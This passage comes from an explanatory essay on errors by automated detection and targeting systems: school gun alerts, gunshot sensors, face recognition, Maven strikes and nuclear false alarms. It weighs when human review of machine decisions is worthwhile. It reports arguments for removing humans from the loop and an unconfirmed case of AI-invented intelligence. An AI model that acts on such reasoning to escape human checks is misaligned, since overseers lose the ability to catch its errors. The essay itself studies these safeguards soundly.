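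Some of the alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the students' lawyers slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that more than 99% of the alerts were false.

With base rates this low, the reviewers' decision is far more informative than the software's score. In an invented example, 1 in 100 forwarded alerts shows a real gun, and the reviewers cancel 99% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 1% of the real ones. Of 10,000 alerts, they let through 99 real ones and 99 false ones, so an alert they validate has a 50% chance of showing a real gun. They cancel 9,801 false alerts and 1 real one, so for a cancelled alert the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The officers at Kenwood didn't have the alert's status, and without it a screenshot could belong to either group.

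### What the company, the schools and the county concluded

Days after the incident, Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The school superintendent also defended the software. In a joint statement that month, the school system and the county police promised more training and reminders about who should contact whom.

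The inspector general reported in late 2025 that Omnilert "did not show any bias" and had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag. The inspector general based the finding on bias on how the software works: it analyses objects and doesn't consider race. The software could still make more frequent errors for some skin tones, and the finding doesn't cover the people who handled the alert. Allen's grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

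The inspector general recommended that the district train staff twice a year, reconsider how many people receive alerts, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. In November 2026 the district was still using the system in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

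By then Omnilert had apologized to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its first statement had described the software and the reviewers accurately, but the system also sent alerts to people who had no part in the review and could still summon armed officers. On the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers suggest a more direct remedy than retraining. Every cancellation would be logged in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone.

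Omnilert says its system flags anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A student wounded in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing the company because its software raised no alert, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Omnilert's chief executive said at the time that the gun had not been visible to the cameras, as quoted in Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If so, a more sensitive setting would have produced more false alerts without detecting the gun.

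### Alerts about gunshots

At Kenwood a search proved the alert wrong within minutes, but officers who answer a gunshot alert often find an empty street, which does little to show whether the alert was right. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts. Software works out where a bang came from by comparing when it reached each microphone, and the company's staff listen to the recording before they alert the police.

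Chicago's Office of Inspector General audited 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which the company had confirmed as probable gunfire. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. In a 2024 audit, New York City's comptroller found that of 940 alerts in June 2023, police had confirmed 122, or 13%, as shootings. In the eight months he sampled, the share ranged from 8% to 20%. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, while New York kept it.

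The company, now called SoundThinking, replied that a lack of evidence doesn't mean nobody fired a gun. People pick up cartridge cases, revolvers don't eject them, and witnesses may not want to talk. The company cited an accuracy of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% across all its customers. Those figures come from an analysis it commissioned, and they depend on police departments reporting mistakes.

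Both sides' numbers can be correct. At those rates, about 91 of every 1,000 alerts lead to evidence of a gun crime, and police report about 5 as false. Nobody knows what caused the other 904. The company in effect counts them as gunfire, while critics often count them as false alarms. An officer who finds nothing usually can't prove that there was no shot, and so has no mistake to report. As an estimate of how often alerts are right, 97% is therefore probably too high, and 9% is too low.

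Even a correct alert identifies only a place, not a person. In March 2021, Chicago officers responded to a ShotSpotter alert on a street where a man had fired a gun. One officer chased Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old who had been with the man, and killed him less than a second after the boy dropped a pistol and began to raise his hands. In January 2024, Chicago officers answering another alert heard a bang, and one of them shot at a boy who had been lighting fireworks, but missed. Because the alert had led the officers to expect gunfire, a firework was easy to mistake for a gunshot.

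Chicago's inspector general also found that some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down people there. These officers were treating hundreds of unconfirmed alerts as grounds for suspecting anyone on the street.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Face-recognition software converts the face in a photograph into a set of numbers, compares them with those of faces in a database and returns the closest matches, each with a similarity score. It can do this even when the culprit isn't in the database, and the best match is then the innocent person who looks most like him. Police guidelines therefore usually describe a match as an investigative lead, which gives detectives a reason to look into someone but doesn't identify the culprit.

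In Detroit, a facial recognition search using a frame of security video from a shop theft led police to Robert Williams. The state police report on the match warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. A detective showed Williams's photograph, along with five others, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The detective had received the full warning, but he went ahead because the contractor's choice looked like confirmation.

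The line-up identification was weak confirmation, because the software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

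In another case, a Louisiana detective obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid without mentioning software at all. The detective wrote that a "credible source" had identified Reid, The New York Times reported in 2023, but the source was a face-recognition match. The judge therefore had no reason to ask how reliable such matches are, and Reid, who lived in Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face-recognition match and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

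Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a witness picking the matched person from a line-up, without other evidence linking that person to the crime. A Maryland law that took effect the same year similarly requires independent evidence. These rules work only if detectives follow them. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 police departments whose detailed records it had reviewed had arrested people after a match without independent evidence. The Maryland law wouldn't have helped the boys at Kenwood, because it covers facial recognition and not gun detection.

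### How policing differs from war

Soldiers may attack an enemy fighter because of who he is, even while he sleeps, but police have no class of people they may attack on that basis. American officers may use deadly force only when they have probable cause to believe that a person threatens serious physical harm, and they need reasonable suspicion even to stop someone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun at a bus stop did not justify searching him. A camera alert is arguably better evidence because it comes with a picture, but an officer who has the picture and doesn't look at it is also harder to excuse.

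In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin only if the issuer had grounds for suspicion, so rewording a weak alert as "armed suspect" doesn't make the stop lawful.

In 2009, a San Francisco police camera misread one digit on Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen grey truck. She was driving a dark red Lexus. The officers with the camera couldn't read the plate in their blurry image, and the sergeant who stopped her assumed they had confirmed the plate. Officers held her at gunpoint. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, since the sergeant could have read the plate himself.

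Few crews who fire on the wrong aircraft face such a review, and the Pentagon was still withholding its Minab report months after the strike. In police cases, by contrast, plaintiffs can demand body-camera footage and dispatch records. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the events leading up to a shooting and not only the moment of danger, which makes it easier to examine what officers knew before they arrived. But officers are immune from damages unless they violated clearly established law, and cities often settle before a court decides who was at fault.

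Police usually have more time than an air-defence crew. Seventeen minutes passed between the cancellation at Kenwood and the first officer's arrival, and nobody had fired a shot or reported a threat. There is a good argument for sending someone quickly. In 2022, police waited 77 minutes to confront a gunman at a school in Uvalde, Texas, while wounded children lay inside. But sending an officer to look is a separate decision from pointing a gun at a boy, which does far more harm if the alert is false. A 1% chance of a gun may justify sending the officer and still be far too low to justify aiming at the boy. If officers rush up to a suspect with their guns drawn, they give up their extra time and may have to make their next decision as fast as an air-defence crew.

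In both settings, people failed to pass on a correct judgement. An analyst had noticed the changes at the Minab site years before the strike, and part of Iran's military had cleared Flight PS752 to leave. At Kenwood, one of the three people who cancelled the alert worked for the same police department as the officers who drew their guns.

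## Whether people should keep the final decision

Three people at Kenwood High School judged the alert correctly, but police still handcuffed four boys. Even so, governments describe a human decision as the main protection against a machine's mistakes, usually in terms they have not defined.

### What the official texts require

The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Because the rule covers design, a weapon can comply if its operator has a chance to judge, even if the operator never has enough information to do so. American diplomats defended the vague wording in a 2018 paper for treaty talks, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs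 different checks from a bomb meant for a house, but the directive sets no minimum for either.

The phrase dates from 2012 and survived a revision in 2023. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the revised version was still in effect in spring 2026. A Pentagon official told him that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive is looser than that because it also permits autonomous weapons.

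The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) says the executive branch can also waive or reinterpret it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill so that humans retain authority over lethal force. In July, members of both parties pressed for human oversight of AI weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies make the more exact demand that an operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

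The usual phrase in treaty talks is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. States have never agreed on what makes control meaningful. Based on a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) propose three conditions in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. They must also be able to abort. Together, these requirements come close to requiring information, competence and authority, and operators also need time to scrutinize a choice.

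Requiring human judgment is different from requiring human control. A soldier who fires a self-guided missile may have judged the target carefully but can't control the missile after launch. An operator with a stop button has some control, but may have no basis for judging when to press it.

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, and Russian objections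 blocked a mandate for a binding treaty, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), which also lists the United States and Israel among the opponents.

Even a binding treaty might not cover Maven, the software in the Minab case. The definition under discussion covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes, so the definition leaves it out, however little those people check the recommendations.

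In 2023 the United States launched a third text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", and for training that helps users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. It isn't binding, and it doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. A February 2023 draft called for human control over all actions critical to using nuclear weapons, but the final version that November left this out. American policy has also shifted since then. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators criticized the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 order on the government's use of AI in national security.

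### The argument for human authority

The case for requiring a person's decision rests on four premises:

1. Machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee.
2. A person can notice such a failure, because people know things that are not in the machine's data.
3. That person will have the time and the standing to refuse.
4. Someone must be able to answer for a death.

If the first three are true, human authority will prevent some wrongful killings. The fourth would support human authority even if it prevented none.

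Software can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Patriot's software mistook a Tornado for a missile, and the Air Force's recognition program was most confident about images it got wrong. But people also fail unpredictably, as the Vincennes operator did when he announced a descent while his console showed a climb. Engineers who find a software fault can fix it in every copy, whereas commanders have to train each new operator from scratch.

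Identical copies of a program also repeat the same mistake. Suppose 100 operators each make a fatal error on 1 day in 100, independently of one another. On most days there will be one error or none. If 100 copies of a program have the same average error rate but share a single fault, there may be 99 days without an error and then 100 errors at once. An army can recover far more easily from scattered mistakes than from a hundred mistaken launches on the same day. This is a good reason to have a second check that fails differently from the first, though that check may not have to be a person, since a different kind of sensor might do.

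A person can check a machine's recommendation against knowledge from outside its data, such as flight schedules, holidays, and what a school playground looks like. But many operators see only what the machine displays. Letting people refuse recommendations also means they will refuse some correct ones, sometimes because of algorithm aversion.

That price can be calculated. Let w be the share of the machine's recommendations to fire that are wrong. A reviewer stops a share s of the wrong ones and a share r of the right ones. With C_false as the cost of striking a non-threat and C_miss as the cost of sparing a threat, the review reduces the expected cost when

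w × s × C_false > (1 − w) × r × C_miss

Suppose that 5 of 100 recommendations to strike are wrong, and that a reviewer stops 4 of those 5 but also 10 of the 95 right ones. The review is then worthwhile if striking a non-threat is more than 2.5 times as bad as sparing a threat. A planned strike on a house almost certainly meets that condition, because the crew can usually return the next day if the target turns out to be genuine. The review is almost certainly not worthwhile when a missile is heading towards a ship with 300 people on board.

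Whether human review is worth keeping also depends on how accurate the machine is. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer behaves as before, review is worthwhile only if striking a non-threat is at least about 130 times as bad as sparing a threat. If machines become that accurate, people who defend human review will need reviewers who rarely stop a correct recommendation, or a reason that doesn't depend on counting errors.

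In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) notes that armed forces automated missile defence because people could not react fast enough to a mass attack. She expects that keeping a person fully in the loop may become "a major liability" elsewhere too, and reports that some Chinese military thinkers foresee battles too fast for human thought. On this view, an army will lose if it waits for its officers to decide and its enemy does not.

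This objection is convincing where the enemy sets the pace, but in a planned campaign the attacker largely sets its own. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said his command had built a system to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Incoming missiles did not force the command to work at that rate. Speed has military value because an enemy hit everywhere at once can do less in return. But a commander who cuts review time to strike faster has chosen to accept more mistakes, and can't then say that the pace of war made review impossible.

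When the enemy's speed determines how quickly a crew must respond, people can make the decision earlier. A ship's captain can choose when an automatic gun may fire, in which direction and at what kind of object, and can switch it off when friendly aircraft return. The captain is making a real decision if he or she knows what else will be flying. Asking an operator to supervise every shot can do more harm than good. Bode and Watts argue that automation has left air-defence crews with "minimal but impossibly complex roles" in which they are "unintentionally, set up to fail".

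Deciding in advance to fire is easier to accept when the targets are missiles, which carry no people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and restrictions on the rest.

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon can already be held accountable for what it does, much like an officer who orders an artillery barrage. Requiring someone to approve each shot may only add a junior person to blame, what Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

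The commander can answer for less than it seems, though. A News points out that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, when or where. That person can explain why they accepted the risk, but not why a particular man seemed to be a fighter, because nobody made that judgement. Some people consider this decisive. Representative Don Beyer said in a statement quoted by Axios that killing a person must never be a machine's decision alone.

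If an autonomous weapon would kill 5 civilians by mistake where human crews would kill 10, someone who defends human authority purely for accountability has to accept the 5 extra deaths. That seems hard to justify, especially when governments so seldom hold anyone accountable, as after Minab. But no army has published evidence that it faces this choice. Until one does, giving the decision to a person with the means to check mostly serves both accountability and accuracy.

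### Three nuclear alarms that officers disbelieved

Defenders of human judgement often cite the false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. In each case people doubted the alarm, but for very different reasons.

| Date and place | What the alarm showed | What else the officers knew | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American headquarters | A large Soviet missile attack | Crews at the radar and satellite stations saw no missiles | Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system |
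| 3 June 1980, American headquarters | 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | Screens in different headquarters disagreed, and the sensor stations saw nothing | A faulty computer chip put 2s into messages that should have contained zeros |
| 26 September 1983, a Soviet bunker near Moscow | 1 American missile, then 4 more | A real attack should have involved far more missiles, the satellite system was new, and no radar had confirmed the launches | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds |

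Forces began responding to the American alarms before officers dismissed them. In 1979 fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines.

The officers at NORAD found the mistake by telephoning the people who ran the sensors, which didn't take unusual courage or intuition. In both American cases, the fault lay between the sensors and the headquarters screens, so the stations could supply data it hadn't affected. The officers also had plenty of practice with false alarms. A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 150 over 18 months, four of them serious enough to raise the alert level of American forces.

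Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, had less information to work with, because the sensor itself was wrong. The ground radars had detected nothing, but that was weak evidence of a false alarm, since missiles launched minutes earlier would still have been below their horizon. His best clue was the small number of missiles reported. Kania describes his decision as a guess based on gut instinct, but also says he understood that the United States would start a war with a massive volley.

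That clue could justify a lot of doubt. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Petrov had thought an attack and a malfunction equally likely before he saw the number of missiles. If only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few, compared with half of all malfunctions, seeing five would reduce the chance of an attack from 50% to about 4%. This reasoning depends on knowing how the Americans would attack. If they had planned to start with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders, it would have misled him badly.

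Petrov judged the alarm by whether it fitted the attack he expected, and the crew of USS Vincennes judged an airliner the same way. Petrov's expectation was about the form an attack would take, so the data could contradict it. The Vincennes crew expected an attack to happen, and they read a climbing aircraft as a diving one. This difference in expectations is more useful than the contrast Kania draws between the two cases, which treats Vincennes as an example of too much trust in a machine, although the ship's system had recorded the climb correctly.

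### How far to trust the Petrov story

The incident became public only in the 1990s, and most of its details come from interviews Petrov gave many years later. He gave varying accounts of how certain he had been, once putting the odds at about even. By then he knew how the night had ended, so he could easily have remembered having better reasons than he had at the time.

The popular story that one man saved the world also overstates Petrov's power. He could not launch anything. He reported to superiors, who had other sources and would have had to persuade the country's leaders. Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that the Soviet Union would never have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data. Russia has an interest in saying so, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also doubted that the alarm would have led to a launch. But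 Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the country's leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack. Petrov probably removed a real danger, though nobody can say how large it was.

Faulty memory has also affected American accounts. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was about to call the president when he learned that someone had loaded an exercise tape. The story apparently merges two alarms, since the hour fits the one in June 1980 but the tape fits the one in November 1979, which happened in the middle of the morning.

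Selection bias affects these cases even more than memory does. No country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union, so an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have a perfect record. The three alarms are good evidence that warning systems fail in strange ways and that outside information can expose the failure, but they don't show whether officers would believe a true alarm.

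### USS Stark: a real attack that nobody stopped

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors and injuring 21.

The ship had tracked the aircraft on radar. At 22:09 the captain, Glenn Brindel, had a radio operator ask the aircraft to identify itself, but it answered neither that call nor a second one. At 22:10 he learned that the aircraft had locked its fire-control radar onto the ship. The aircraft fired its first missile from about 22 miles away, a distance an Exocet covers in a little under two minutes.

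The crew had reason to stay calm because the United States did not regard Iraq as hostile, and Iraqi pilots over the Gulf were hunting tankers that traded with Iran. On nearly every other evening, treating such an aircraft as harmless would have been correct. Iraq's president later said that the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker, which would mean that the pilot had also fired on a radar contact he misread.

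But the radar lock should have changed the Stark crew's estimate of the threat. A year later, the captain of Vincennes held fire at 20 miles because he had seen no sign of that kind. Brindel's rules of engagement also let him defend Stark after a warning.

He had several options short of shooting at the aircraft. The crew could have locked the ship's radar onto it as a warning, turned the ship to give its guns a clear view, launched decoys, or sounded the alarm for battle stations. None of these steps would have killed an innocent pilot, but nobody took them before the first missile struck, and the ship's automatic anti-missile gun stayed on standby. A captain who considers only firing or waiting will need very strong evidence before doing anything, but a 5% chance of attack is reason enough to launch decoys.

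Stark therefore offers mixed evidence for keeping the final decision with people. The crew had that decision, with time and information, and made it badly. An automatic gun might have done better against the missiles if the ship had turned to give it a clear shot, and there was little risk of mistaking a small object skimming the waves towards a warship for an airliner. Automatic fire against aircraft would have been riskier. A machine set to fire at any silent aircraft that locked its radar onto the ship would have protected Stark that evening, but it might also have killed Iraqi pilots who were only looking for tankers.

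The lesson the Navy drew from the attack contributed to the opposite error. The United States revised its rules in the Gulf to stress that captains did not have to wait for the other side to fire first. Less than 14 months after the attack, Vincennes shot down Flight 655.

### Whether AI has made targeting safer

Supporters of military AI argue that identifying targets more accurately should reduce civilian deaths. Airwars, a British organization that records civilian harm, tested this claim on American strikes in Somalia. Its study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. The Intercept published the same article as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

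Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, with a minimum number of civilian deaths for each period. Shabibi used them to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

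| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so greater deadliness accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

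Other changes around the same time could each have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the "near certainty" standard for strikes there. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so comparing those nine months with the period afterwards would separate their effects somewhat better.

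A larger problem is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 may have involved no software. The article acknowledges that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

The study therefore can't show that Maven killed anyone in Somalia. It is better evidence against the claim that AI had already made strikes safer, because a large improvement should have shown up in the figures unless the looser rules hid it. The software was also an early version. Manson writes that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, though these results aren't specific to Somalia. We can't judge how the 2026 software performs from those results or the death toll. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but this is a general assurance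 without strike figures to support it.

Greater accuracy also may not reduce total harm. If software cut civilian deaths per strike by a third but made targets so easy to find that commanders struck twice as often, total deaths would rise by a third. Finding more targets faster is one of Maven's purposes.

One strike in the article shows that software can detect a vehicle correctly and still leave people to work out who is in it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm workers died, and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they had been driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

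### What the Pentagon's assurance establishes

Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Nothing published about the Minab strike contradicts him, since people approved it.

In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI targeting questioned the value of such an assurance. One argued that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Hegseth and the witness can both be right, because he described who takes the last step and the witness was asking what that person knows when taking it. Just Security, citing automation bias, makes a similar objection to rules that treat human control as a safeguard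 in itself.

Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into Minab would have to examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Hegseth's statement doesn't help answer that, because an officer who spent an hour comparing images and one who approved a list of fifty names in 17 minutes have both made a human decision.

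The senators who wrote to Hegseth about Minab also asked for an investigation of a second incident. According to press reports that nobody has independently confirmed, US forces called off an operation to intercept a target after false information, possibly invented by an AI system, appeared in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. If the reports are accurate, an investigator could find out who noticed the error, what they compared it with and how they got the operation stopped. Those details would be better evidence of human control than a signature on an approved strike.

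## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Investigators usually recommend safeguards after an accident but seldom learn whether they work, because the accident might not have recurred anyway. Experiments can separate a safeguard's effect from luck, but most have used simulators, office tasks or medical images, with no lives at stake. Hospitals have also counted errors before and after changing a procedure. These studies are closer to real work, but it is harder to tell from them which part of the change helped. Many safeguards proposed for lethal force have no such evidence and rest on the judgement of people who have studied the failures.

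### Showing how old and how healthy the data are

On USS Gettysburg, a blank IFF field looked the same whether or not the equipment was working. A better display would put a warning beside the field, such as "IFF faulty since 6 p.m.", and show which sensor reported each position and when. For a building in a target database, the useful date is when someone last confirmed its use, not when someone last reviewed the entry.

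The Navy has some evidence for such displays. In 1990, in response to the Vincennes disaster, it began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Researchers built a display that plotted each track's past behaviour and listed the evidence for and against its being a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to keep believing it was one. In simulator trials, small teams of experienced officers who used the display recognized dangerous contacts sooner and more often took defensive steps in time. The trials tested several new features together, so they don't show how much the track history helped by itself.

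A 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a problem similar to a missing reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Participants in a simulated infantry battle had a device that queried other soldiers and displayed "friendly" or "unknown". Those who knew how reliable the "unknown" signal was relied on it more sensibly than those who had to learn its reliability from experience.

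Extra information can also overwhelm a crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The pilots faced so many warnings that they had great difficulty recognizing a stall. Crews also learn to ignore a warning that is always on, so a display should warn them only about faults that change what a label means. The display can't warn them about a fault the system doesn't detect, such as a radar that works normally but points the wrong way.

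### Showing how uncertain the machine is

In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots flew a simulator with software that advised them on icing. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the others also saw a confidence rating that changed. The second group had fewer icing-related stalls.

Display layout also affects how people use a combat-identification aid. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that participants relied on such an aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the label with its reliability than when the display showed them separately. Showing reliability as a percentage in the corner of the screen may therefore do little to help.

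A 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and others found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a prediction program but did not make their final decisions more accurate. For that, participants also needed knowledge that the program lacked. Similarly, an officer who learns that a label is only 60% certain still needs another source of information to check it against.

This safeguard fails when the software is overconfident, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program was. Test results from similar conditions, such as "right on 30 of 100 images in snow", would probably be more useful than the software's own confidence score.

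### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. To prevent this, an analyst could describe a recent satellite image before seeing the building's label in the database. Someone who saw the painted walls and football pitch at Minab without the words "naval facility" would probably have suggested that it was a school.

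Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an army that lets its staff choose the design may well lose the benefit.

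Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and others, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Judging first does not guarantee independence either. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants answered before the machine did, and many still abandoned correct answers. The safeguard would be stronger if the first answer stayed on file and disagreements went to someone else, though this is a judgement, not an experimental result. The safeguard roughly doubles the work on each target, which a planning staff can manage more easily than a radar crew.

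### Requiring a source that does not share the same feed

A second report helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. American officers, for example, identified false warnings of nuclear attack by telephoning the sensor stations. Someone approving an air strike might compare a database entry with a new image, or a radar track with a list of returning aircraft.

Adding another person is not a sufficient safeguard. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice that other instruments contradicted, and just as likely to miss events the automation had not reported.

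Independent sources can be expensive and slow to obtain, since a new satellite image may take hours and a second radar needs its own crew. The check can also fail when sources that seem independent share an origin, as when a lawyer's memo and an analyst's map both take the words "naval facility" from the same database. Recording where each claim originated would let the approver see the shared origin.

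### Software that searches for reasons to reject a target

Software normally helps staff find targets, but it could also search for evidence that a site is not a valid target, such as a school's listing in a business directory. Palantir reportedly added such tools to Maven after Minab. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account of the Minab inquiry inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk* (2026).

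Experiments on human judgement support the idea. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction. This reduced bias, while telling people to be fair did not. But these experiments don't show that software can find the right counterevidence. To judge Palantir's tools, outsiders would need to know how many wrong targets they catch and how many valid ones they flag as wrong.

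Even good software for finding civilian buildings on a target list can make a review worse if reviewers stop checking the targets it doesn't flag. Suppose a list includes 50 civilian buildings. Careful reviewers without the software catch 80% of them and miss 10. The software catches 60%. If the reviewers still check every target, and their misses are independent of the software's, only 4 get through. If they check only the targets the software flags, at least 20 get through, twice as many as without the software. A message listing what the software searched and what it couldn't search would be safer than a green tick.

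### Holding fire when contact is lost

A crew that can't reach headquarters needs a rule for what to do. The safer default is to hold fire, except in self-defence. Iran had such a rule, but the operator who shot down Flight PS752 fired anyway.

Commanders could back the rule with a technical lock that lets a launcher without radio contact fire only if the crew deliberately selects a self-defence setting. The United States already puts coded locks on nuclear weapons. An air-defence lock carries a different danger, because an enemy could jam the radio and leave a city undefended.

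The self-defence exception therefore needs careful wording. If it covers only attacks on the launcher, the crew must let a missile through to the city, but the PS752 operator could have used a broader exception that included the city, since he believed a cruise missile was heading for Tehran. Commanders who want isolated crews to defend a city should close the airspace first. This puts the decision with people who have time to make it, although no experiment supports the advice.

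### Reading orders back and making firing modes unmistakable

Read-back, in which the recipient of an order repeats it, lets the speaker correct a misheard word. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues studied 822 telephone calls from hospital laboratories in 2004 and found that read-back exposed 29 errors, a rate of 3.5%. Read-back takes only seconds, but on a busy radio channel those seconds delay other messages.

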